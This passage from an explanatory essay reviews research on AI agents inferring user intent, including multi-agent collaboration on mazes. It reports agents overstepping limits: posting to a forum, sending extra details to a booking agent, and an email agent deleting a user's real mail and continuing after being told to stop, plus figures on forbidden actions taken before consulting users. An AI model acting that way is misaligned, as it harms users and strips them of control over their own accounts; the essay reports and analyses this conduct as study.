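The forum case fits neither description well. The user's words were clear and no rule prohibited posting, so the agent had to judge how far its permission to consult a forum extended. People can disagree about such limits. In another task, a user wanted an agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human annotator judged that it had overstepped and the AI judge disagreed, though the two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs the annotator checked.

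SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a much plainer case. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real, much larger inbox it began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop. The system appears to have lost her instruction when it condensed the mail to fit its working memory. Yue had already said what she wanted, so retaining the instruction mattered more than predicting her intent. Knowing what people generally object to might still have served as a backup, since most people would want to approve the deletion of their mail.

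Asking the user first may help agents avoid overstepping. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, agent system, reasoning level and type of work. However, the researchers did not assign agents to ask, and the simulated user always refused a forbidden action when the agent proposed it. In 214 of the 313 overstepping runs where the agent contacted the user, it had already taken a forbidden action before making contact.

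More reasoning did not reduce overstepping overall (19.3% at the low reasoning level and 19.1% at the high one). Three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, but completion rate did not correlate with the rate of overstepping across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning level and agent system.

Users seem to catch many of the problems themselves. Brinsa (2026), in *Fact Brief*, cites a study of real coding sessions in which developer pushback accounted for 91.49% of the visibly resolved cases and corrections by the agent for 2.99%. That count may miss problems the agent fixed without comment. Still, relying on users to catch mistakes resembles the Minecraft games, where builders could act first because the architect saw every block. It works when a developer reads each change, but much less well when an agent sorts someone's mail overnight.

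### Two agents with half a map each

Agents also work with other agents, each with its own files and permissions. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested how well 32 models collaborate when each agent has only part of the information. Two agents had to agree on a route through a six-by-six maze. Each had a copy with about half of the cells hidden, and together the copies gave the complete maze. The researchers also tested each model alone, first with the complete maze and then with both half-hidden copies.

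Half the models were close to perfect when given the complete maze. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two partial maps on their own. Nearly all did worse when a model worked with another instance of itself and each held only one of the partial maps. So most models had trouble with the conversation rather than with merging the maps.

In one exchange between two Grok-3 agents, the first gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the second read them as (column, row). The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither agent had a reason to ask, as with the parked van in the Map Task.

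Better collaborators prevented this at the start. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining its coordinates, stating the starting position and asking for the information it lacked. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols on the map meant. When the two worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did, where 1 means reaching the goal. When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its looser style. Even a single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weak models, but o3 helped less the later it was brought in.

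People usually speak first when they work with an assistant. Davidson and colleagues suggest that if models copy the style of whoever opens the conversation, a vague first message could make even a strong model less careful. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence comes from pairs of models working on mazes. Davidson and colleagues also compare the mazes to programming, where two agents may each see only some of the files and must agree on names and folder structure.

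One remedy is for partners to say how sure they are. Otherwise, an agent that is 55% sure of a move and one that is 95% sure both say "left". Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, had agents exchange probabilities for the possible moves instead. In a simplified problem with three pieces of information, they prove that partners who exchange only their preferred action never get beyond what the first speaker knew, and so choose the worse action in a quarter of cases. Partners who exchange exact probabilities end up using all three pieces. On the mazes, however, the probabilities that language models stated were often no more useful than a bare choice of move. They helped consistently only after the researchers adjusted them to match how often the models were right. Similarly, in the puzzle experiments, hedging helped only to the extent that it reflected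 real doubt.

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) ran 400 conversations between copies of GPT-4o on four tasks that divided information or abilities between the partners. The pairs succeeded in 60.5% of the conversations, ranging from 34% on a tangram task to 80% on a task that involved finding the differences between two scenes. Another copy of GPT-4o listed the errors in each conversation. Ignored feedback was the clearest sign of failure, occurring in 78.5% of the failed conversations and 21.5% of the successful ones. For example, one matcher learned that two symbols in its sequence were wrong, tried another sequence, and then submitted the original again.

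Part of this difference arises because a pair that keeps failing receives more negative feedback to ignore. But when Hernandez and Wilson added instructions against the errors they had found, such as never resubmitting a rejected answer, success rose to 70.5%. Prompting could therefore prevent some of the failures, at least in a model that is now old. Neither a matcher that resubmits a rejected sequence nor an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut has misread its partner's intent.

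### The case for spelling everything out

If misunderstandings come from missing information, users could prevent them by providing it, and there is strong evidence that this works. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weaker models tested on the freelance jobs, passed three-quarters of them when it had the full requirements. The models that Laban and Hayashi studied lost hardly any performance when they received the scattered pieces of information in one list. Users can increasingly hand over a long, well-specified job and expect working software.

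Users can also state limits, and developers can enforce them. An agent without permission to delete mail cannot delete any, whatever it predicts its user wants. Zhang and colleagues left such controls out to see how agents would behave without them. Agents would presumably overstep less often with controls in place. When a harm is serious and foreseeable, blocking the action is safer than relying on the agent to infer intent correctly.

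But writing a full specification takes work, and the user has to know in advance what will matter. The researchers who used DR Tulu often noticed what they had left out only when they read the answer. Freelancers' clients kept adding requirements well into the job. Some users also lack the vocabulary to say what they want, which may be why they need the agent. Permissions are imprecise too, since the same account that lets an agent read a forum may let it post there, and a user who blocks posting today may want a reply sent tomorrow.

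Intent prediction is now mostly about inferring what users don't think to write down. An agent has to judge which gaps it can fill by looking at the files, which ones call for a question and which make no difference. It has to revise its interpretation of the original request when a later message gives it reason to. It also has to recognize limits that seem too obvious to state. The woman who asked for the round basket with the lid didn't tell the robot not to tip out her sewing, because it didn't occur to her that anyone would.
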